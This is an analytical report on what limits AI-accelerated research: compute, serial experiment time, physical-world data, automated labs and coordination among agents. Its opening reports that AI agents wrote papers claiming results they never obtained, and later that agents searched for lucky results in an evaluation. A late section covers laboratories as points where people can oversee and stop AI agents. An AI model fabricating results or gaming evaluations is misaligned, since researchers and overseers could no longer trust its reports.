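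Many papers written by AI agents looked good at first. An automated reviewer that read only the text gave papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about the same average score as papers people had submitted to a leading conference. Scores fell when reviewers could also see the code and results. About half of the agents' papers relied on too few experiments, and some reported results that the agents had never obtained. Such mismatches between paper and results appeared in 5% of the papers by Codex, OpenAI's agent, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

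Zhang and colleagues then repeated the eight topics that needed AI chips, using Codex and much faster hardware. Codex's average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 on a scale of 0 to 10. They conclude that the agent's ability to design experiments was the limit, and compute was not.

They are probably right for this agent and task. Codex often called its own papers pilot studies and ran few experiments, so it had little use for more chips. But they tested only one agent this way, and the paper describes the faster hardware as one chip in one place and eight in another. The models were also older than those in InnovationEval.

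A better-designed agent can make use of extra compute. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent for machine-learning competitions that runs experiments on many chips in parallel and evaluates them more reliably. With eight chips it could run about eight times as many experiments, and its performance kept improving as it got more compute, whereas earlier agents had stopped improving within a day. Extra trials are easier to use in competitions, which have a clear score to aim for, than in open-ended research. Together the two studies suggest that compute limits an agent only after the agent is good enough to use it.

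### Which constraint binds now

These records give a mixed picture on the signs of a binding constraint described earlier. One sign is that people will pay a lot for a little more of the scarce thing. By August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent compute a day, and a tenth of its researchers were using more than $7,000. By November, Udinmwen reports, some were using up to $23,000 a day. These figures use customer prices, and OpenAI's own costs may be lower, but the company clearly values the compute highly. Nobody has published a similar figure for an extra hour of code review or of a senior researcher's judgment, so the value of compute can't be compared with the value of either.

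Researchers also quickly find new uses for freed compute. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure systems, soon after pausing some of its training for safety reasons. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop. Researchers had other work waiting, so compute was still scarce, though these figures don't measure how useful that work was.

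Another sign that human review is a constraint is that people spend money to get around it. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code before merging it. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That makes it likely that human review was slowing Anthropic down. Whether it still is depends on how often the company accepts a change that only Claude has reviewed, which Anthropic doesn't disclose.

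AI should also do best at research that needs little of the scarce input. On Anthropic's standard test of speeding up a small training program, its models improved from a 3-fold speedup in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The task needs little research judgment because the goal and the scoring method are fixed in advance, and agents do far worse when they have to choose the question themselves. But the task also needs little compute and no checking by hand, so shortages of judgment, compute and human checking could each explain part of the difference.

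The evidence is consistent with a company being short of several inputs at once, as would be expected if managers keep moving money and people to whatever is holding it back. The records are clearer for agents working without people, which are limited by their judgment and their ability to carry out work carefully well before they are limited by compute.

### If compute were plentiful

All of this evidence comes from companies that are short of chips, so some of it would not apply if they had plenty. The researchers interviewed in 2024 named compute as their main limit, so their other answers are more useful here. One researcher said that robotics, protein folding and fusion control all need real-world data, which would arrive extremely slowly compared with how fast AI could think.

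Plentiful compute would make one part of research judgment, choosing which experiments to run, less important. When chips are scarce, a bad choice wastes them, so a researcher who chooses well is very valuable. With enough chips, a company could try every plausible idea at once. Anthropic's backlog of ideas would shrink if agents could carry them out properly.

Deciding which results to trust would become more important. Suppose that one idea in a hundred works, and that every good idea passes its trial, but so do 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, about six pass, one of which is good. Out of 10,000 ideas, about 595 pass, of which 100 are good. The company has a hundred times as many good ideas, but someone has to pick them out from almost 500 bad ones that also passed.

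Compute can do much of that sorting. If the company repeats each successful trial independently, only about 25 of the bad ideas pass a second time. But repetition removes only errors due to chance. If the benchmark is faulty, or a method works in small models but fails in large ones, every repeat will give the same wrong answer. An agent that deliberately searches for lucky results, as both agents did in InnovationEval, makes the problem worse unless something outside its control checks the results.

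The evidence on judgment is also likely to go out of date. Claude's results on choosing the next step improved noticeably in five months, and the models in ResearchArena are already several generations old. A company that gets plentiful compute in the 2030s will have very different agents, so today's failure rates are a poor guide to how much human help it will need. But the company will still have to wait for a full-size training run to finish to learn whether a promising small result holds up.

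## Serial experiment time

Serial time is time that extra workers, machines or money cannot shorten. It can delay both a company waiting for a training run and a biologist waiting for cells to grow. Finding it means identifying a project's critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before.

*Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of why scientists hesitate to use AI for physical work, describes a neuroscience doctoral student's experiments. He spends six months acquiring and training rodents and three months building, by hand, the delicate devices that will record their brain activity. He then implants the devices, in surgery that can take ten hours, and runs the trials. The animals don't need the devices while they are training, so if a colleague built them during that time, surgery could begin after six months instead of nine. A machine that built the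 devices in a day would then save the colleague a lot of work but wouldn't bring the surgery forward.

Many delays in science are not serial time in this sense. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists waits for shared equipment, grants that take 12 to 18 months from application to award, and mouse colonies that take many months to breed. A second machine would shorten the wait for equipment, and a funder could decide faster. But in some mouse models of disease, researchers get their first useful result only after the animals have aged, and neither money nor a quicker decision can shorten that wait.

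### What sets the length of a wait

Some experiments have to wait for natural processes. Human cells in a dish commonly take about a day to divide, and a mouse takes around two years to grow old. Researchers can sometimes shorten the wait. Metal parts crack after many repeated loads, which may take decades in a bridge, but a testing machine that applies 50 loads a second gets through ten million in a little over two days. The machine can't speed up rust, which also weakens the bridge and takes years to form.

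Other delays depend on current methods. Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point, after which shortening it further requires a different training method.

The number of rounds of trial and error matters as much as the length of each one. Suppose a biologist needs ten rounds, each with two weeks of planning and analysis and two weeks of cell growth, for a total of 40 weeks. An AI that did the planning and analysis instantly would cut this to 20 weeks. If it also chose experiments well enough to need only five rounds, the project would take ten weeks, with each round still requiring two weeks of cell growth.

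### The retraining argument

AI research has a similar cycle. Suppose a company takes a year to develop each new model, with nine months of thinking and coding followed by a three-month training run. If AI made the thinking and coding instant, the cycle would still take three months, so progress would be four times as fast. This is the core of the argument that retraining blocks an intelligence explosion. Each generation of AI has to finish training before it can help build the next, and AI researchers have to wait for that training however fast they think.

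The argument is much weaker if the runs get shorter. Suppose each cycle lets the company halve the length of the next run. The runs then take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, and their total never reaches six months. The pattern would have to break at some point, since the tenth run would last about four hours and the twentieth about fifteen seconds, but by then the company would have trained many generations of models.

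Halving a training run on the same chips also halves the compute, so algorithms must become twice as efficient just to produce an equally good model. Suppose they become three times as efficient in each cycle, which is roughly what Epoch AI estimates for a year of recent progress. If each run is half as long as the last, a factor of 1.5 remains for making the model better. Ten cycles then multiply effective training compute by 58, which equals 3.7 years of algorithmic progress at the recent pace, rather than ten. The company makes this gain in six months. If it had kept every run at three months, the same gain would have taken about eleven months.

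Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) answers the retraining argument by trading some software progress for shorter training runs. Its median guess is that once AI does all AI research, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company must also halve the training run, which a sixth doubling allows. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20% longer. The slowdown is greater in an extreme scenario where one doubling of software would otherwise be enough, because retraining raises the number to two.

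Forethought also simulated the explosion, starting from software that improves about ten times as fast as it does today. The table shows how many months pass before AI capabilities become infinite in the simulation.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

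These delays are far longer than 20% because the simulations begin with full-length training runs, whereas the simpler calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their runs all along. Retraining would therefore cause a longer delay if fully automated AI research arrived suddenly than if it arrived gradually.

The delay in the simulations comes partly from waiting and partly from a shortage of compute, because retraining takes half the compute that would otherwise go to research. The delay from the shortage would shrink if compute were plentiful. On the other hand, the simulated company keeps adding to its existing model. Starting from scratch each time, as the retraining argument supposes, would make the delay longer.

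The reply also assumes that a company can use better efficiency to shorten its runs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate how much shorter the runs need to be. If the first run takes two months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each is 25% shorter, they fit into eight months. But the returns parameter r must also stay above 1, and efficiency used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models. Eth and Davidson concede that meeting both conditions may be impossible.

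Eth and Davidson also point out that some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and short rounds of fine-tuning, need no long training run. A company could use these to keep making its AI researchers more productive while the next model trains. How far such methods can go without a new model is unknown. Eth and Davidson think training time is likely to cause delay, but they leave open whether it would be a barrier.

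### How long training runs last

Epoch AI examined 38 of the largest language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Forethought put a typical run for a leading model at about three months in early 2025. Companies lengthened runs as one way of using more compute, and the extra time accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

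There is an economic limit to this. A company that starts a long run commits itself to today's chips and algorithms, and a competitor that starts later can use better ones. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that has to finish by a fixed date gets effective compute in proportion to

L · e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips giving 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, g is about 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years. That matches Epoch AI's median estimate of 8.6 months (range about 6 to 14 months). If past trends continue, the largest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between 2025 and 2029.

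Under the same formula, companies benefit from shorter runs when progress speeds up. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about a month. The 30-day column in Forethought's simulations is therefore probably a better guide than the 100-day one, provided month-long runs are technically possible for the models in question.

Adding chips shortens training only up to a point. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, in the largest training run in its history, according to Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026). With plentiful compute, a company could use a million. Training is a long series of adjustments to the model's internal numbers, each of which starts from the result of the last. Extra chips let each adjustment use more data, which reduces the number of adjustments needed until the extra data adds almost nothing. Extra chips can also finish each adjustment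 sooner, until moving data between them takes longer than the calculations. Forethought acknowledges that if companies can't spread training across chips well enough, retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more than it estimates.

Training agents on long tasks adds another wait, because an agent has to finish an attempt before anyone can score it. If each adjustment to the model waited for a set of eight-hour attempts, a thousand adjustments would take eleven months, however many chips were used. Companies can overlap the attempts, but the model then learns partly from what an older version of itself did. Tasks that take days would make this worse.

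An experiment may not give an answer as soon as it finishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model, and that tests of AI agents on short research tasks leave out this delay.

### Ways round waiting in science

Outside the data centre, the time it takes to test an idea varies enormously between fields. Mathematicians and programmers can often check a candidate solution immediately, at almost no cost. According to Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, this let AI systems generate and score huge numbers of candidates, and so improve bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result may settle only part of the question. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts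 that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can remove delays in checking.

Simulation replaces a slow physical experiment with a calculation. A drug company might simulate how a million compounds bind to a protein, then test only the best hundred in cells. Plentiful compute makes this much more attractive. But a simulation can't reveal the effects of processes it leaves out, such as liver damage through a mechanism nobody has modelled. The company can find such effects only through physical experiments, which now come at the end, when a failure wastes more work.

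Researchers can measure an early indicator that usually comes before the outcome they care about. In a cancer trial, for example, they may check whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. This can save years, but the link between the indicator and the outcome may not hold for a new treatment.

People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, saved lives. It compared them with placebos in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed in a preliminary phase, so by this early indicator the treatment worked in all of them. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebos.

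A capable AI might ease this problem by finding indicators that track the outcome more closely. It could also make the problem worse. If researchers ask it to search millions of compounds for those that move an indicator most, some of the top candidates will do nothing for the patient.

Testing many variants at once reduces the number of rounds of experiments. Suppose a method for growing tissue involves ten yes-or-no choices, each of which depends on the ones before, and each round takes two weeks. Settling one choice at a time takes 20 cultures and 20 weeks. If the laboratory tries every combination of five choices in each round, it needs 64 cultures and four weeks. Trying all the combinations at once takes 1,024 cultures and two weeks. With thirty choices, though, a single round would need more than a billion cultures. The laboratory would also have to know all the choices in advance,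 but early results often suggest something nobody had thought of trying.

### Which parts of biology speed up

Recent estimates agree fairly well that AI helps biologists most with work outside the laboratory. Blekhman describes two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that took hours to do reading, hypothesis formation and data interpretation that would normally take a team weeks or months. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found researchers using AI a great deal but getting less help from it in the laboratory. This finding is more credible because it comes partly from a company that sells AI to scientists.

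TsviBT (2026), in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, asks what would happen if AI stopped gaining new kinds of ability. TsviBT distinguishes tasks that might go 10 or 100 times faster from those that would speed up only a little, such as designing novel experiments and developing conceptual understanding.

The time saved by speeding up a task depends on the task's share of the critical path. Blekhman calculates that if reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The 5% is only an illustration, and better hypotheses could also save whole rounds of experiments.

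*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats insights, rather than experiments, as the part of science that has to happen in sequence. It supposes that insights make up 10% of scientific work and that the other 90% is routine. By Amdahl's law, that limits science to about ten times its present speed, which fits Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. The agreement is weak support for either, because the paper could as easily have assumed 5% or 20%. Insights do have to come in order, but a very capable AI might need only minutes for each. It would still have to wait for the experiment that prompts the next one.

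So far, agents are poor at choosing that experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. The best agent met 41% of the grading criteria. Overall, the five agents met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was and 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment to run first.

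In one task, a compound had set off an unusually strong signal in dying cells, and nobody had tested whether the signal was killing them. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. When each experiment takes weeks, running the wrong one first delays the work by weeks. Yet the agents seem to have had the knowledge they needed. Every agent got this decision and four others wrong, but GPT-6 Astra got all five right when each prompt included one more sentence pointing to the relevant evidence. The agents' judgment could therefore improve quickly. The benchmark has weaknesses, since its criteria follow what the laboratory decided, which may not have been the fastest route, and the company behind it sells this kind of data.

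Errors also waste more time when experiments take long to redo. The neuroscience student in *Beyond the Desk* was reluctant to rely on AI for advice because one mistake in surgery could kill a rat he had spent months training. An AI that saves him an hour of reading must be very reliable to save him time overall.

Waits in experiments may be easier to shorten than they look. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* puts biology's intrinsic timescales at hours to days, which suggests that many month-long projects consist largely of repeated rounds, preparation and queues. Capable, a San Francisco start-up, says it can go from designing a drug with AI to having experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman notes that only one of the six parts of Capable's system does the designing. Much of the speed comes from keeping mice on site, getting protocols approved in advance and having veterinarians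 on standby. But a one-day test can't show what a drug does over years, so Capable has shortened only the wait for early signs of a drug's effects.

### Time to notice and time to find out

Slow feedback gives people time to respond. If a new model takes three months to train, outside evaluators have roughly that long to study the current one before its successor exists. In the example where each run takes half as long as the last, they would have only hours by the tenth generation. Eth and Davidson count retraining delays as extra time for society to prepare. But these delays are unreliable protection, because a company can give an existing model better tools overnight, and competition pushes companies to shorten their runs.

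Slow feedback also delays evidence of harm. Doctors were widely prescribing flecainide and encainide before a trial showed how dangerous they could be after a heart attack. If AI made medical discoveries ten times as fast, then by the time a side effect that takes ten years to appear was discovered, researchers would have produced as many new treatments as they once did in a century, some of them based on the same mistake. Trials can look for early warning signs, but only for kinds of harm that someone has thought of.

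AI models raise the same difficulty. If researchers want to know how two years of daily use affects teenagers, the study must take at least two years. A developer that releases a new model every three months will have replaced the one in the study eight times by then. The researchers would then have to judge how much of their findings still applies to the model teenagers are using.

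## Data from the physical world

A two-year study of teenagers is slow, but it also produces a record of how they fared, which no computer could have worked out in advance. Such records are physical-world data. They can be missing even when they are quick to collect. A blood test takes minutes, but nobody knows what it would have shown in people who never had one.

People need physical-world data for two purposes that are easy to confuse. An AI system needs examples of rewiring to learn how to rewire houses. A chemist needs a measurement to find out whether a new compound harms the liver, because even the most skilled chemists don't know the answer.

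Better AI reduces the need for examples much more than the need for measurements. An AI that becomes twice as sample-efficient needs half as much data to learn a skill, so it can learn electrical wiring from half as many recordings of electricians. But someone still has to test a new compound to measure its properties.

### A drug nobody has tested

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows what reasoning can do without new data. For a drug that either works or doesn't,

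odds after seeing the data = odds before × P(data if it works) / P(data if it doesn't)

If everything on record is equally likely under two hypotheses, it can't change the odds between them, even for a superintelligence. Usually the record contains some clues about which is true, and a better reasoner finds more of them.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, the scarring behind 1.4 million cirrhosis deaths a year. He chose two drugs based on the literature and his long experience, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist chose three. In his tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring, according to the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). Five drugs are a tiny sample, and the account comes from Co-Scientist's developer.

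Suppose one plausible drug in ten works. A laboratory that tests them one at a time needs ten tests on average to find one that works. If better reasoning raises the success rate to two in three, the average falls to one and a half. The laboratory still needs the final test to confirm that the drug works, unless existing evidence already settles the question. If that test uses liver cells in a dish, a positive result still doesn't establish whether the drug helps patients.

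A better reasoner also chooses better measurements. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), AI models had to find the law governing a system with three variables. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 found it in all ten trials in which it measured at least three points across the region with an anomaly. Its reasoning was good enough once it had that data, and its failures came from not measuring there. A model that prefers simple laws and measures only where its candidate laws disagree can miss an anomaly. The paper recommends spreading early measurements across wide gaps.

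In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) considers the objection that capable agents should make choosing and checking easy too, since both involve reasoning. He answers that no amount of reasoning gives a model access to a measurement nobody has made. He also describes a system that generated ideas for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts took it no further from its starting point, although it kept finding new links between them. More compute would have produced more links, but by then a new measurement may have been more useful.

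### Can a shortage of data stop an intelligence explosion?

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is mostly about examples. It describes three ways in which an AI company can run short:

- Quantity: the company needs more examples of a kind it already has, such as coding exercises of the same difficulty.
- Quality: its examples show the right skill, but at too low a level.
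- Coverage: it has no examples of the skill, such as how to operate the machines in a particular factory.

Forethought expects progress in three phases. First, companies scale up today's methods until AI matches people at AI research. Next, a software intelligence explosion takes place inside data centres. Finally, AI learns thousands of specific jobs across the economy.

Forethought thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the start of all this. Limited text already reduces the gains from larger training runs. There is plenty of code to learn from, but very little data on how good researchers decide what to try. If skills learned on one task keep carrying over poorly to others, companies may have to build training exercises for most parts of AI research.

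Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to be a problem during the explosion itself. Better software achieves the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Quality is more of a problem. Companies now improve their data largely by collecting demonstrations of skills people already have. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Once AI is better than the best people, it has no one to copy. It must then create better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking at length about each one. Forethought considers this harder but possible, because it is easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it.

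Today's models understand the Transformer because their training data includes millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, but an equally important technique invented by AI would start with none of these. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers while still needing far more examples than they do, so it may be worse at using its own inventions than at using ours. AI could write the missing tutorials itself, but that takes effort, and models often learn less well from AI-written text than from human text. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

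Forethought argues that losing human data would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because every step would become harder by about the same factor. For example, if each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before, making every doubling take 50% longer leaves that ratio unchanged. The paradigm tax might disappear once AI learns as efficiently as people. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

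But the extra difficulty may not stay the same. In this example, if good data became a third harder to make with each doubling, the doublings would stop getting shorter. That is unlikely in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. It is more plausible for research judgment, because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. Companies' data has already been approaching the level of top experts in many areas, and Forethought notes that if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

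Some past progress in algorithms depended on training runs growing larger. This is a serious problem, but Forethought sets it aside as a shortage of compute. If progress would be half as fast without that growth, the returns parameter r would fall from Forethought's earlier median estimate of 1.2 to 0.6, too low for progress to accelerate. Plentiful compute would not fully solve this, because larger training runs would also need more data.

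### From digital tasks to physical ones

After the intelligence explosion, AI still has to learn physical jobs. Forethought expects it to need no more examples than a person does, and perhaps fewer. This might come from better training algorithms, learning on the job without retraining, practice on artificial data, or an entirely new approach. In a fast explosion, AI would develop these methods on digital tasks, so they would have to transfer to physical ones.

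Forethought argues that a training method can transfer to new tasks even when a model trained with it does not. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, a program that learns games, mastered both. The Transformer began with text and now also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved on the savanna but can handle string theory. Unlike evolution, AI companies can also try a method on very different tasks and keep working on it until it transfers.

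The distinction is sound, but these examples don't fully support Forethought's argument. AlphaZero knew the exact rules of each game and could practise against itself millions of times, but nobody has a complete set of rules for rewiring an old house. The Transformer can control robots, but only after training on robot data. The human example shows transfer in the other direction, from a physical environment to abstract subjects. An apprentice electrician learns quickly partly because they have spent almost twenty years handling objects.

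Companies could test their methods on a few real tasks, as Forethought suggests, and would probably notice if those methods failed to transfer. But each test would take as long as the physical task itself.

Training data for robots is especially scarce. Text accumulated online for decades before anyone trained a language model on it, but few robots have done varied work, so no comparable record of their movements exists. DROID, a collection of robot-arm demonstrations released in 2024, contains 350 hours of data and took 50 people a year to gather. Money can ease this shortage. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI reported having 270,000 hours of data on handling real objects. But the company still has to gather each hour in the physical world, and data from one kind of robot hand may be less useful for another.

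### Three hundred years of experience

Forethought proposes that 1,000 people per job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience. The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people would work a total of 4,000 months, or 333 years. At 40 hours a week, that is about 690,000 hours, many times what anyone works in a lifetime.

However, unlike a record of one long career, 1,000 short recordings don't show anything that takes more than four months, such as a whole school year or a repair that fails after two winters. They are also likely to miss rare events. An emergency that happens once per thousand years of work has only a 28% chance of appearing in the recordings, yet it happens about once a day in a trade with 365,000 workers. And a head camera doesn't record how hard an electrician turns a screw. Forethought accepts that learning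 would take longer for skills specific to one role, where AI would have to follow a single person.

Many companies may refuse to share such recordings, because an AI trained on them could help their competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, since the trained system would be useful across the whole economy. Alternatively, it could train a system that only the data's owner may use. Once one company in an industry had such a system, its competitors would find it hard to keep refusing to share their data.

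The exclusive deal is the more convincing answer, but it gives up most of the 300 years of recorded work. A company with 20 people in a job would need almost 17 years to record as much work as 1,000 people do in four months, so the deal would depend much more on AI being as sample-efficient as Forethought hopes. Forethought guesses that AI will learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, but public hospitals, schools and power grids face much less competitive pressure.

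### When work produces the data

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which data is a by-product of work. In its simplest version, each task produces data only about itself. Let yᵢ be the amount of task i that people or machines do, and Dᵢ the stock of data about it. Then

dDᵢ/dt = yᵢ

machines' productivity at task i = fᵢ · Dᵢ^η, with η between 0 and 1

The factor fᵢ is lower for tasks that are harder to learn from data. The exponent η determines how quickly the benefit of extra data declines. To become twice as productive, machines need four times as much data if η is 0.5 and sixteen times as much if it is 0.25. In this model, workers also produce data, which helps train the machines that replace them.

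The constant-elasticity function combines the tasks into total output. If σ is no greater than 1/η, machines eventually take over every task. Because η is below 1, this always happens when tasks are weak links. If automation stopped, machines would keep improving at the tasks they already did, so machine work would become cheap compared with human work. Meanwhile, people's work would keep adding data about the remaining tasks, and eventually a machine would be cheaper than a person for the next one. If σ is above 1/η, the economy can instead concentrate its machines on the tasks with the most data and leave some of the others to people permanently.

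Full automation takes a very long time if the number of machines is fixed, because the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time. For example, if the share is proportional to 1/t and people do 40% of tasks in year 10, they do 20% in year 20, 10% in year 40 and 5% in year 80. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, automation proceeds at a constant rate, so each halving takes the same amount of time. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, people keep the last tasks because human labor is cheaper, even though machines could do the work.

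The result changes when firms can keep adding machines. Growth then explodes within a finite time, so data slows automation but never caps it.

Data about one task can also help machines do others. If chains of these links connect all tasks, machines eventually take over everything, whatever the values of σ and η. But they may quickly take over a core of closely connected tasks with plenty of data while people go on doing most other work. Software might be in the core and building repairs outside it, in which case the economy would look much like that of 2026.

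Farboodi and colleagues keep fᵢ and η fixed in their model, so machines never become more sample-efficient. Forethought expects sample efficiency to improve, and that would shorten the long wait for the last tasks. The model also covers only examples, so it leaves out questions that nobody's ordinary work answers, such as what an untested drug does to the liver.

### What scientists are short of

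Scientists who use AI already report having more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Hall reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

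A growing backlog of untested ideas could mean that testing is the binding constraint, or that AI produces many ideas that aren't worth testing. The survey didn't measure the ideas' quality, though Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many seem worth considering. Most respondents didn't say that physical experiments or data collection held them back. Nearly a quarter did, and the share was about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

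The time AI saves scientists also shrinks when they have to check its output. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time on checking. Checking a prediction of what a protein does requires making the protein and running the experiment.

Usage data shows a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers hardly used Claude for the 20% of tasks that AI is theoretically least able to do, a group that includes most physical tasks. They also used it little for data collection, although they rated this among the most important parts of research.

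The same study offers scenarios, not forecasts, for research output in statistics and computer science. It estimates that AI's current abilities could roughly double output, and that automating every non-physical step could raise it at most 15- or 16-fold. Under Amdahl's law, a limit of that size would mean that physical steps make up 6–7% of the work, even in these fields, which involve very little laboratory work. Where physical steps take half the time, output could at most double.

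### Automated laboratories

Robots can do much more of the work of each measurement. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them and examine the results with X-rays, and an AI agent chooses what to try next. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert.

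Taking more measurements doesn't always settle a scientific question. In 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. Interpreting the X-ray results had been harder than running the experiments.

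Automated laboratories also suit some fields better than others. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can mostly handle certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. DeBardeleben expects them to help most where samples, procedures and instruments are standard, and least where scientists depend on rare observations or a few large facilities. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), systems that propose new experiments generally recombine known procedures. Running known tests faster won't help if the right test hasn't been invented.

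AI companies are paying for laboratories, which is one sign that measurements are scarce. Google DeepMind has created one inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in September 2026, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*. Anthropic says in *Claude accelerates protein design* that testing AI-designed proteins in a laboratory still takes weeks.

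Some developers hope to need fewer experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes "virtual cell" models, which are meant to predict how cells respond to drugs without testing them. Such a model uses many old measurements in place of a new one, so it should work best for drugs that resemble those already tested. The old measurements also need to include failures, but *Scaling Science* (2026) notes that scientists are more likely to report results that support their hypotheses. Automated laboratories could help by recording every failed run.

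### Control points and the demand for data

As long as AI depends on laboratories for new measurements, people can watch and stop it there. An agent that designs a dangerous virus on a computer still needs someone to supply the materials and equipment to make it. DeBardeleben recommends that automated laboratories screen proposals for safety before running them and keep records of those they reject. Overseers could then see what agents had tried to do as well as what they did.

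Some of these controls could weaken as laboratories become easier to use. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared way for AI agents to operate microscopes, robotic arms and other equipment, which cuts the work of connecting devices from weeks to hours or minutes. A shared connection would make it easier to record commands and block dangerous ones, and Anthropic is developing safety tests with early users. But it also plans to make the standard open source, after which laboratories could use it without those checks. Controlling laboratories also does little to restrain AI that improves its own software, since that work needs no laboratory.

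Collecting so many examples also raises problems of privacy and consent. If companies recorded 1,000 people in each of 1,000 jobs, a million people would wear cameras at work. The recordings would show patients, pupils and customers, who may never have agreed to take part. Workers might find it hard to refuse an employer, even when the recordings are meant to train AI to replace them. But sensitive data can sometimes stay under its owner's control. Google DeepMind points to OpenSAFELY, which gives researchers secure access to health data, as a possible model for AI agents.

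Companies can also get data by putting AI to work before it is very good. Self-driving cars produce more data the more they drive, and in Farboodi and colleagues' model that data stays useful forever. When tasks are weak links, the model even implies that some machines should be shifted towards tasks with little data, because the whole economy benefits from what they learn. The model includes the value of that data but not the injuries a machine might cause while learning. A company deciding when to put a car on public roads also has an incentive to give too little weight to injuries, because it keeps the data while other road users bear part of the risk.

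## Coordination among many agents and organisations

With enough chips and laboratories, a company could put a thousand AI agents on one project. The agents would still have to divide the work, share what they learned and fit the results together. This takes coordination bandwidth, the capacity to exchange and reconcile information.

Fast communication between agents doesn't guarantee coordination. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each member of a group an AI assistant and had the assistants place one shared food order or booking. One person always had a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. Someone had sent this request to the agent that completed the order in 94–99% of cases, but that agent had taken it in before ordering in only 47–67%.

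A team with a single goal can fail because its members built parts that don't fit together. Conflicting aims are a separate problem, and can exist even between parties that understand each other perfectly, such as two firms bidding for the same contract.

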